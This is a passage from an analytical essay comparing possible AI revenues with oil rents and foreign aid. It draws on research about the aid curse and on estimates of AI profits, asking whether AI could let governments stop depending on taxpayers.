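There is little sign so far that AI is making Gulf governments need their citizens more. Even if the UAE had 100 large data center buildings with the same small staffs as Virginia's, and gave every permanent job to a citizen, the buildings would employ 5,000 people, or about one Emirati in 200. Most workers in the country are foreigners. Private companies with at least 50 employees must raise the Emirati share of their skilled staff each year, to reach 10 percent by the end of 2026. The rule suggests they wouldn't otherwise hire many citizens.

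Saudi Arabia has about 20 million citizens and needs far more jobs. Amazon has promised to train 100,000 of them in cloud computing and AI, but the training doesn't guarantee them work. The PIF, the country's sovereign wealth fund, is expected to put more into AI as it moves away from expensive construction projects, according to EnterpriseAM. Data centers need fewer staff than hotels and factories once they open, so this shift would leave fewer jobs for each dollar invested. It could also weaken the government's incentive to bring more citizens into the workforce, which may already have helped Saudi women. Their participation in the workforce roughly doubled after 2017 as the government tried to build up industries outside oil.

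Taxes in the Gulf have risen without an expansion of political rights. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in 2018, and Saudi Arabia tripled its rate in 2020. The UAE began taxing most company profits at 9 percent in 2023. Saudi Arabia still has no elected national legislature. In the UAE, the rulers select the voters who choose half of an advisory council. Qatar held its first elections for two thirds of its legislature in 2021, then abolished them after a referendum in 2024.

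The tax increases followed falls in the oil price and mostly came before the AI projects, so they provide little evidence about AI itself. They are modest evidence against the idea that people gain representation soon after they are taxed. The link between taxation and representation is especially weak in the UAE, because about nine in ten of the residents who pay the sales tax are foreigners who can't vote.

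The Gulf states also differ greatly in how long they could support their citizens from investments. Mubadala alone has $385 billion, or nearly $400,000 for each Emirati. The PIF has roughly $900 billion, or about $45,000 for each Saudi. If AI investments do well, the UAE could plausibly support its citizens even if they didn't work, while Saudi Arabia would probably still need most of its citizens to earn a living.

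## Foreign aid as an alternative comparison

Most countries have neither a leading AI company nor enough oil money to buy shares in one. If AI took over the work their people now sell abroad, their governments might come to rely on payments from richer governments or from AI companies. An oil exporter owns something that many buyers want, but these governments would depend on a few payers who could attach conditions or stop paying. Foreign aid already works this way, and some governments depend on it heavily. *The curse of aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) reports that aid supplied two thirds of Burkina Faso's government budget in the late 1980s.

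Not every payment from AI companies would resemble aid. Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean with about 16,000 people, controls the internet ending ".ai". Registration fees brought in nearly a quarter of its government's revenue in 2024. The fees come from many customers, none of whom could dictate terms to Anguilla, so this income is closer to oil money.

### The aid curse

The case against aid starts from the first of Ross's three links, between taxation and accountability. In *Does Foreign Aid Promote Democracy?*, Knack (2003) notes that aid, like oil money, may let a government avoid bargaining with taxpayers.

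Aid also gives the government someone else to answer to. Donors often pay for projects outside the national budget, so parliament never reviews them. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, sets conditions that a president can use to push measures past a reluctant legislature. Mkandawire (2010) argues that donors who spent a lot on promoting democracy in Africa also tried to keep decisions about aid away from elected politicians.

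Djankov and colleagues tried to measure how much aid harmed democracy in 108 recipient countries between 1960 and 1999. Donors may send more aid to countries where democracy is already failing, which would make aid look harmful even if it had no effect. The researchers therefore used only the part of aid that they could predict from a country's income, its population and signs of donors' strategic interest, such as being in Central America.

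"The Curse of Aid" found that a country at the 75th percentile for aid, such as Chad or Haiti, lost between 0.6 and 0.95 points on a ten-point democracy scale over five years. A country at the 75th percentile for oil lost only 0.02 points. The comparison is misleading because the sample consisted of aid recipients, which seldom include big oil exporters, so a country at the 75th percentile for oil probably had little oil income.

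The long-run estimates allow a fairer comparison between aid and oil. Aid averaging 1.9 percent of the economy over four decades would take a country from the average starting level of democracy to none. Oil income would have to average 12.2 percent to do the same, so a dollar of aid appears to do about six times as much harm to democracy as a dollar of oil income.

This is hard to take literally. Mali received aid averaging 7.1 percent of its economy between 1970 and 1999, yet it became a democracy in the 1990s. Another weakness is that the method uses being in sub-Saharan Africa as one sign of donors' interest, which works only if being there affects democracy solely through aid. If African countries had other obstacles to democracy, the method would attribute the effects of those obstacles to aid.

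Knack allowed for regional differences directly and found no effect of aid on democracy, positive or negative. He compared countries' democracy ratings in 1975 and 2000, using two rating systems and measuring aid against both national income and government spending. The result was the same for the 1990s alone. Knack points out that some programs may have helped democracy while other effects of aid undermined it, leaving no visible change on average.

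### Cash and clinics

Economists call aid fungible if it leaves the government with more money to spend as it likes. A cash grant is fungible, but a clinic is fungible only if the government would have built it anyway and can now spend the money it saved on something else, such as police.

Altincekic and Bearce (2014) argue in *Why there Should be No Political Foreign Aid Curse* that rulers would struggle to use aid to repress opponents or buy them off, because aid is less fungible than oil revenue, carries more conditions and is less constant. They found no link between aid and several measures of repression or of buying off opponents.

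How freely a ruler can spend aid depends partly on what the donor wants. *Aid is Not Oil* (Bermeo 2016) models a democratic donor buying a favor from a dictator, such as a vote at the United Nations. Suppose the dictator would accept either $2 million in cash or $3 million in clinics. Cash is cheaper for the donor, but it helps the dictator stay in power. A donor who minds helping him enough will pay the extra million, while one who urgently needs many favors will mostly send cash.

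During the Cold War, donors often cared more about what a government could do for them than about how it ruled. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, received hundreds of millions of dollars a year for helping to fight communists in Angola. After the Soviet Union collapsed, most poor countries mattered less to donors, who could be more selective about which dictators they funded.

Bermeo tested this on 129 developing countries between 1973 and 2010, counting how often a country moved at least three points toward democracy on a 21-point scale in a single year. During the Cold War, countries that received twice as much aid per person had about 15 percent lower odds of such a move. That link disappeared after the Cold War, but countries with twice as much oil revenue per person still had about 9 percent lower odds.

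Each year's five largest recipients of American military aid were an exception. In those countries, more economic aid was still associated with less democratic change after the Cold War. This estimate is based on few cases, since at most 90 of the 1,666 observations from that period can come from this group, but it fits the theory well.

Donors have sometimes used their leverage to help citizens. In May 1992 they froze most aid to Malawi over its human rights record. A year later President Hastings Banda, who had ruled since independence, lost a referendum on keeping one-party rule, and in 1994 he lost the presidency. But Malawi may be unusual. Knack cites a study of 29 cases in which donors cut or threatened aid for political reasons between 1990 and 1996. Political freedom improved afterward in only 13, and in several of those the pressure had made little difference.

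### Money that keeps any government in place

In *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, Morrison argues that the source of a government's nontax revenue hardly matters. He groups oil income from state companies with aid, borrowing and everything else a government can spend without taxing its citizens. In his theory, this money makes both dictatorships and democracies more stable. A dictator can spend it on poor people who might otherwise revolt, and a democracy can use it to tax the rich less, which gives them less reason to back a coup.

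Morrison's data for 1973 to 2001 support both parts. Dictatorships with more non-tax revenue spent more on health, education, housing and welfare, and democracies with more of it collected less tax on incomes and profits. Falling from the top tenth of countries for non-tax revenue to the bottom tenth would more than double a dictatorship's chance of regime change and raise a democracy's chance nearly thirteenfold.

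If AI payments had the same effect, an established democracy living on them might become safer, while people under a dictator might get better clinics but have less chance of ever voting him out, much as Omanis did.

Bermeo reran Morrison's analysis separately for each period and found that aid was associated with stability only before 1989, and income from state-owned companies only after 1991. If the two had the same effect, they should have been associated with stability in the same periods. Morrison's aid figures also left out goods and services that donors provided directly, which are the hardest kind of aid for a ruler to divert.

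### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Morrison counted regime changes in either direction, whereas Bermeo counted only moves toward democracy. If aid kept democracies democratic and dictatorships dictatorial, its average effect on democracy could be close to zero, as Knack found. Dutta, Leeson and Williamson similarly argue that aid reinforces the political direction a country was already taking. But Knack also found that the effect of aid did not depend on how democratic a country was at the start.

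The end of the Cold War explains some but not all of the rest. Djankov and colleagues report that their result also holds for 1989 to 1999, when Bermeo would expect it to disappear. Bermeo could not rerun their analysis because the files were unavailable.

Experiments help separate citizens' influence from donors'. *Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments in Ghana and Uganda. In one, researchers told Ugandans in detail how much aid or oil money there was and what it could pay for locally. People who heard about aid were no more willing to monitor or punish officials than people who heard about oil. Neither kind of money made people much less demanding than before, which counts against the theory that windfalls make citizens passive.

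If citizens treat aid and oil revenue alike, any political advantage of aid over oil probably comes from the donor. Bermeo's argument is therefore the most useful one for AI, because it depends on what the payer wants. It gives little reason for optimism if the payer does not care how a country is governed.

### What an AI company would want for its money

| | Oil revenue | Foreign aid | Payments from AI companies |
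|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the amount? | The exporter and the world market | Donor governments | The company, within any contract or law |
| Conditions | Few | Often political, but donors enforce them unevenly | Probably about land, electricity, data and taxes |
| Steadiness | Prices swing, but sales can last for decades | Can stop within days | Lasts while the company is profitable and needs the country |
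| Freedom to spend | Almost complete | High for cash, low for projects that donors run | High for fees, lower for free services |
| Does the payer care about citizens? | Rarely | Sometimes | Mainly when they affect its business or reputation |

Companies that pay for access to a country have often cared little about its people. In 2004 a US Senate investigation found that American oil companies in Equatorial Guinea had made large payments to officials, their relatives and businesses they controlled. An AI company choosing a data center site would want reliable electricity and a government that keeps its promises, and a dictator might be able to offer both.

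A company might instead offer free AI tutors or medical advice. This resembles aid in the form of clinics, which is hard for a ruler to misuse. But if the tutors replaced teachers the government was already paying, the government could spend those salaries on something else, which would make the gift almost as fungible as cash.

Governments that grew rich from AI might give more aid than the companies would. There is a precedent in the Gulf monarchies, which began giving large sums to poorer Muslim countries when oil prices soared in 1973. This aid had few strings attached and rose and fell with the oil price, according to the Beedie School of Business. Ahmed and Werker (2012), in *Unobserved State Fragility and the Political Transfer Problem*, suggest that a ruler with a windfall may give some of it away to make his state less tempting to rebels. In their model, countries that receive a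 lot of aid become more repressive, while those that receive a moderate amount are more likely to have conflict. Bermeo's earlier work found that aid from rich autocracies helped dictators survive after the Cold War, while aid from democracies did not.

Democracies might pay for the wrong things too. In July 2023 the European Union promised Tunisia €105 million for controlling migration, a year after President Kais Saied had dissolved parliament. If AI destroyed jobs in poor countries and more people tried to leave, rich countries might pay many more governments to stop them. Such payments would give rulers money for police but no reason to listen to citizens.

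### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in American development aid. By March his administration had canceled 83 percent of the programs run by USAID, the main American aid agency, and in July the State Department took over the rest. Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defense, with much of the cut coming in 2026.

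Recipients had no vote on the cuts and could have done little to prevent them. Ghana, one of Africa's more stable democracies, faced a funding gap of about $156 million. Conditions on aid can encourage a government to treat its people better only if the money depends on how it behaves. When a donor cuts aid to democracies and dictatorships alike for its own reasons, neither has reason to think that governing well will protect its aid.

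The United States still gives aid, but on different terms. In December 2025 it promised Kenya up to $1.6 billion for health care over five years, and Kenya agreed to increase its own health spending by $850 million. That may be good for Kenyans, but a deal with a foreign government now determines part of their budget.

Losing aid could in principle revive the bargain with taxpayers. Ethiopia's parliament approved a new payroll tax in March 2025, partly to replace American money. But Afghanistan shows that new taxes don't always bring representation. Foreign grants paid for about three quarters of its public spending until the Taliban took power in 2021 and donors cut off the government. Within two years the Taliban were collecting about as much in taxes and customs duties as the previous government had, but Afghans still had no vote.

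De la Cuesta and colleagues cite research suggesting that sudden cuts in aid also make armed conflict more likely. A country that lost payments from an AI company could be worse off than Ethiopia, because if AI had already replaced most paid work, the government would have few wages left to tax.

### Payers and recipients

The comparison with aid fits countries that would receive AI money from elsewhere. It is of little use for understanding the United States or China, which would be deciding whether to pay. No donor could block either government from spending its share of AI profits or make that money conditional on elections. Research on aid also deals almost entirely with politics in the receiving country, so it provides little evidence about whether Americans would keep control of a government that had grown rich enough to support other countries.

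## How large would AI rents be next to oil rents?

A government can stop depending on its taxpayers only if another source of income replaces most of what they pay. Oil revenue does this in a handful of countries. For AI to do the same in the United States, AI companies would have to earn far more than they do now. How much more depends on the share of their profits the state could take.

### Oil's share of the economy and of the budget

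According to Our World in Data's *Natural resource rents* (2025), the World Bank estimates oil rents by subtracting average production costs from the price of oil, and its estimates end in 2021. A single year's figure can be misleading because the oil price changes so much. Bahrain's oil rents fell from 23.4 percent of GDP in 2011 to 6.7 percent in 2020, then rose to 10.9 percent in 2021, according to EconDash, which republishes the World Bank's data.

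The rents below are for 2019, the last year before the pandemic, and come from IndexMundi's *Oil rents (% of GDP)*. The revenue shares are rough figures for about the same year and include gas.

| Country | Oil rents, percent of GDP | Share of government revenue from oil and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 42 | About 90%, not counting investment income |
| Iraq | 40 | About 90% |
| Angola | 25 | About 60% |
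| Oman | 25 | About 75% |
| Saudi Arabia | 24 | About 64% |
| Equatorial Guinea | 22 | About 80% |

The revenue share matters more for politics because Ross's three main links all depend on the government's budget. A ruler can use rents to cut taxes, hand out jobs and pay police only if they reach the treasury. Equatorial Guinea had slightly lower rents than Angola relative to its economy, but oil and gas provided a larger share of its government's revenue because it collected so little from other sources.

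Rents can also supply most of a government's revenue while making up a much smaller share of the economy, because governments collect only part of GDP. Saudi government revenue was about 30 percent of GDP in 2019, and oil supplied 64 percent of that revenue, or 19 percent of GDP. Oil rents were 24 percent of GDP, so the state took roughly 80 percent of them.

### Adding up AI profits

Adding up the revenue of AI companies would count the same money several times. Suppose a factory sells chips to Nvidia for $30, Nvidia sells them to a cloud company for $100, the cloud company rents them to a developer for $130, and the developer uses them to sell subscriptions for $160. The four companies' revenues add up to $420, but subscribers spent only $160. Adding up profits mostly avoids this, because each company subtracts what it paid its supplier.

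Profits can still mislead during a building boom. Nvidia records its whole profit when it sells a chip, while the buyer spreads the cost over five or six years. If a cloud company buys $100 of chips and never finds a customer for them, the two companies will still show a combined profit in the first year.

If the World Bank's method is applied to an AI developer, average cost has to include training and research as well as the cost of running its models. Otherwise, ordinary repayment of investment will look like rent. Operating profit is a reasonable starting point because it subtracts these costs. Net profit is less useful because it can swing for unrelated reasons. For example, Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Nolan attributes mostly to an accounting charge on its convertible notes.

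| Latest quarter | Operating profit, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's data center business | 72 |
| Anthropic | –0.6 |
| OpenAI, including stock-based pay | –13.5 |
| Total | 58 |

The Nvidia figure assumes Nvidia's data center business earned the same margin as the rest of the company. This figure is larger than the total, so any error in it matters a great deal. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) mentions an investigation of Nvidia's accounting by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator.

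The big cloud companies are harder to include because, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* points out, they don't separate AI profits from ordinary cloud profits. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, estimate that six of them have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in AI revenue. Spread over six years, that spending costs $200 billion a year. Their figures imply AI revenue of around $180 billion this year, so the six companies are probably making a small loss on AI even before paying for electricity and staff. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports that a Goldman Sachs analysis also found their AI revenue to be below break-even.

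*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* is much more optimistic about data centers. It calculates that a rack of Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $200,000 a year to run, and rents for at least $6.6 million a year at list prices. A fully used rack would pay for itself within about a year. But if everything the six companies bought earned money at that rate, they would collect well over $1 trillion a year. Most of their capacity must be earning much less, probably because they use some of it themselves, give large customers discounts and haven't switched on all of it yet.

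If the cloud companies add roughly nothing, the total in the table is about $230 billion a year, excluding TSMC, the memory makers, Broadcom and other suppliers. Even if these suppliers together earned as much from AI as Nvidia's data center business does, the total would be about $520 billion.

American GDP is about $34 trillion and world GDP is roughly $120 trillion, so AI profits equal 0.7 to 1.5 percent of American GDP, or 0.2 to 0.4 percent of world GDP. Oil rents are still much larger. If oil sells for $70 a barrel and costs $20 to produce, as in the first example, world oil rents come to about $1.8 trillion a year, or 1.5 percent of world GDP.

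AI profits are also a small part of what American companies earn. Total US corporate profits reached an annual rate of $4.3 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to official figures quoted in *AI and the profits boom* (Roberts, 2026).

The same profit matters more in a small economy. TSMC made a profit of about $55 billion in 2025, or roughly 6 percent of Taiwan's GDP, though some of that profit came from chips for phones and other products. At Taiwan's 20 percent company tax rate, this would bring the government a little over 1 percent of GDP. Taiwan is therefore closer to the oil pattern than the United States is, but its government still relies far less on chip profits than Angola's does on oil.

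### What AI has added to GDP

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much larger AI has made the economy, which profits don't show. Furman found that the data center boom had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or roughly $100 billion a year. Including the accompanying stock market boom doubled the effect to 0.6 percent.

These figures are small because the United States imports most of the equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but imports accounted for about one percentage point of that. Furman also left out any gains from workers using AI, and considers the evidence for such gains "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds that AI's effects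 on jobs and productivity are small so far.

AI profits may already be larger than AI's contribution to GDP. This is possible because a company can earn money that would otherwise have gone to someone else. If an insurer cancels an office renovation to pay for chips, Nvidia's profits rise while a builder's fall. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* notes that official statistics may also miss some of the income that American companies earn from chips made abroad. AI could become a large part of the government's tax base without making the country much richer.

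*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats AI as an island that imports electricity and human labor and sells its services to everyone else. In 2025 the American part of this island produced about $274 billion of AI services and model training. Subtracting about $23 billion for electricity and labor leaves an "AI GDP" of $250 billion, or about 0.8 percent of American GDP. This isn't profit, because the wear on chips hasn't been subtracted. The estimate also depends on rough assumptions, such as an even split of computing between training and serving customers.

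Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in dollar terms in 2025, but 27-fold after adjusting for quality. The second figure is mostly due to falling prices for a given level of performance. Governments can tax only the dollars, so AI could become far more capable without bringing in much more tax revenue.

### How much rent would fund half a government

Three numbers determine how much of a government's revenue comes from AI rents:

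AI's share of revenue = (AI rents as a share of GDP × the state's take) ÷ revenue as a share of GDP

The take is the fraction of the rents that the government receives through taxes or ownership. Suppose government revenue is 30 percent of GDP, a little above the American figure for all levels of government. To supply half of that revenue, AI would have to bring the government 15 percent of GDP.

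| The state's take | Rents needed to fund half the budget, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| 15%, the global minimum tax | 100 |
| 21%, the US federal corporate tax | 71 |
| 25% | 60 |
| 60.5%, corporate tax plus a half share in the companies | 25 |
| 80%, as with Saudi oil | 19 |

Under an ordinary company tax, AI would have to take over most of the economy before it could fund half the government's budget. If the government collected as large a share of AI rents as Saudi Arabia does of its oil rents, AI rents somewhat smaller than Saudi oil rents would be enough. The share a government collects therefore matters at least as much as the size of the rents, and governments may struggle to raise it when companies can move their profits abroad.

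Even on the higher estimate of $520 billion, if all of it were taxable in the United States, taking 21 percent would supply only about 1 percent of American government revenue. For AI to fund half the budget, its profits would have to grow 12-fold relative to GDP if the government took 80 percent of them, or 40-fold if it took 25 percent.

Nvidia's net income roughly doubled in the past year, according to Xinhua. If AI profits as a whole doubled every year while GDP stayed the same, they would grow 12-fold in less than four years and 40-fold in a little over five.

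Growth like that would need customers who could pay for it, and much of Nvidia's profit now comes from companies that are spending more than they earn. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their operations bring in. They increasingly rely on lenders and outside investors, who could stop providing money. A ruler with oil, by contrast, sells to people who want to burn it this year.

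The formula can also give a high share because other revenue has fallen. If AI rents are 10 percent of GDP and the state takes a quarter, AI supplies about 8 percent of a budget equal to 30 percent of GDP. If mass unemployment then shrinks the budget to 10 percent of GDP, AI supplies 25 percent of it. The government has lost two thirds of its money and gets no more from AI than before, so the higher share does not make it less dependent on taxpayers.

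### Three shares that people confuse

Forecasts about AI often give its share of output or capital's share of income, but neither can be used as the rent figure in the formula. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, and AI and robots do half the work. Workers earn 35 in wages, and owners of machines, buildings and other capital get the other 65. Of that 65, 55 only covers the cost of replacing capital and an ordinary return on it, so rent is 10.

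| | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of output | 50 | How much of the work machines do |
| Capital's share of income | 65 | Everything that doesn't go to workers |
| Rent's share of income | 10 | What owners get beyond what they need to keep investing |

Taking 80 percent of the rent would raise 8, or about a quarter of a budget of 30. Taking 80 percent of all capital income, as if it were all rent, would in theory raise 52, but investors would stop replacing the machines long before revenue reached that level.

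The shares can move separately. Wossnig cites Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from companies raising their prices further above cost, rather than from productive machinery.

AI revenue could also become very large without producing any rent. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that if the six cloud companies invest as planned until 2030, they will need at least $13.1 trillion of AI revenue over ten years to break even. That averages $1.3 trillion a year, or about 4 percent of today's American GDP. All of it would go toward repaying investors with an ordinary return.

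Governments can tax ordinary capital income as well as rent. In the example, a 25 percent tax on all 65 would raise about 16, more than half the budget, though a real tax would raise less because companies can deduct the cost of replacing machines. A state could more plausibly stop needing its workers through such a tax than through rents of 60 percent of GDP.

### What economic models project

Wossnig's simulation is unusual because it separates AI rent from other capital income. In the main version, the rent stays at about an eighth of output. But Wossnig expects it to rise, because AI companies could charge more as customers came to depend on them and AI would do whole jobs instead of helping people do them. If the rent rises with automation, it reaches a quarter of output, and in the most extreme version it approaches half.

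| Version | Rent, percent of output | Share of revenue at a 25% take | Share of revenue at an 80% take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rent | 12.5 | 10% | 33% |
| Rent rises with automation | 25 | 21% | 67% |
| Most extreme | 50 | 42% | 133% |

The revenue columns apply the formula to a country that is home to the AI companies and raises 30 percent of GDP in revenue. In the last case, if the government took as large a share of AI rents as governments take of oil rents, the money would cover the whole budget with some left over.

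Wossnig calls the assumed AI rent of an eighth of output a minimum, but that share is at least eight times what AI companies now earn as a share of American GDP. If open models keep catching up with the leading models within months, the rent could stay well below an eighth of output.

Estimates of AI's effect on output and wages vary even more. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years, which would leave labor's share almost unchanged. He assumed companies would find AI worth using for only about 5 percent of tasks, and AI can now do much more than it could then.

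At the other extreme, Pascual Restrepo of Yale has modeled an economy in which compute can do all the work that growth depends on. As compute becomes more plentiful, the economy grows much larger and labor's share of income falls toward zero. Wages don't have to fall, because each worker earns what it would cost to do the same work with compute. The rest of the income goes to whoever owns the compute. Most of it is an ordinary return on investment if anyone can build more compute, but more of it is rent if land or electricity is scarce.

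Wages could also disappear without AI companies gaining much. Suppose a country spends 1 percent of GDP on human translators, and competing AI companies then offer the same translations for a hundredth of the price. Translators lose wages worth 1 percent of GDP, while AI sales rise by 0.01 percent of GDP. Customers keep the difference and may spend it on restaurants or nurses, which would create other taxable wages. The risk to wages is greater if AI can do those jobs too.

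Korinek and McKelvey compare this with computer chips, which improved enormously for decades but stayed a modest and fairly stable share of GDP. They think AI may be different because it can replace workers rather than just help them. Once AI can do most jobs, its price may depend less on the previous model's price and more on the wage of the person it replaces. AI prices might then fall more slowly, and the industry's share of GDP could rise quickly. This would require limited competition or scarce compute, since companies with spare capacity would otherwise keep undercutting one another.

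### Would state revenue give a warning?

Drago and Laine propose that we can tell their "intelligence curse" is taking hold when state revenue looks more like that of Saudi Arabia, Norway or the Democratic Republic of the Congo (which gets about a third of its revenue from mining) than that of the average OECD member.

The average OECD country is far from that point. Company taxes supply roughly 12 percent of its tax revenue, while personal income tax and social insurance contributions together supply about half. The company share grew from about 9 percent in 2020, mainly because profits recovered after the pandemic and energy prices rose. The indicator can therefore move by a third for reasons that have little to do with AI.

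A threshold of 30 percent of government revenue can also give false alarms. Company taxes in Ireland and oil in Norway each supply about that share, yet both countries still have competitive elections and high employment. Crossing the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a government has stopped needing its citizens. A threshold of 75 percent, the figure Drago and Laine give for Saudi Arabia, would be more convincing, but citizens might have little power left to respond by the time a country reached it.

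The indicator might also barely change in a disaster. Suppose a government raises 100, with 65 from taxes on work, 10 from company profits and 25 from everything else, which is close to the American federal pattern. If AI halves the taxes on work while company taxes stay the same, revenue falls by about a third, to 67.5, but the company share rises only from 10 to about 15 percent. The government's mix of revenue still looks more like the OECD average than like Norway's.

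A better measure would compare AI revenue with government spending rather than government revenue, since a collapse in wage taxes alone wouldn't raise that figure. In 2019, Saudi oil revenue covered about 56 percent of government spending. In the United States, federal taxes on all corporations, including AI companies, cover about 7 percent of federal spending.

The figure should include dividends from public stakes and any special taxes on AI, because a government could receive a lot of AI money without collecting it as company tax. Officials would also need to know which profits come from AI. Korinek and McKelvey point out that official statistics spread AI across many industries and can't show what a given AI tax would raise. They worry that finance ministries using this data will underestimate the chance of a sudden fall in wage tax revenue and won't have a replacement ready.
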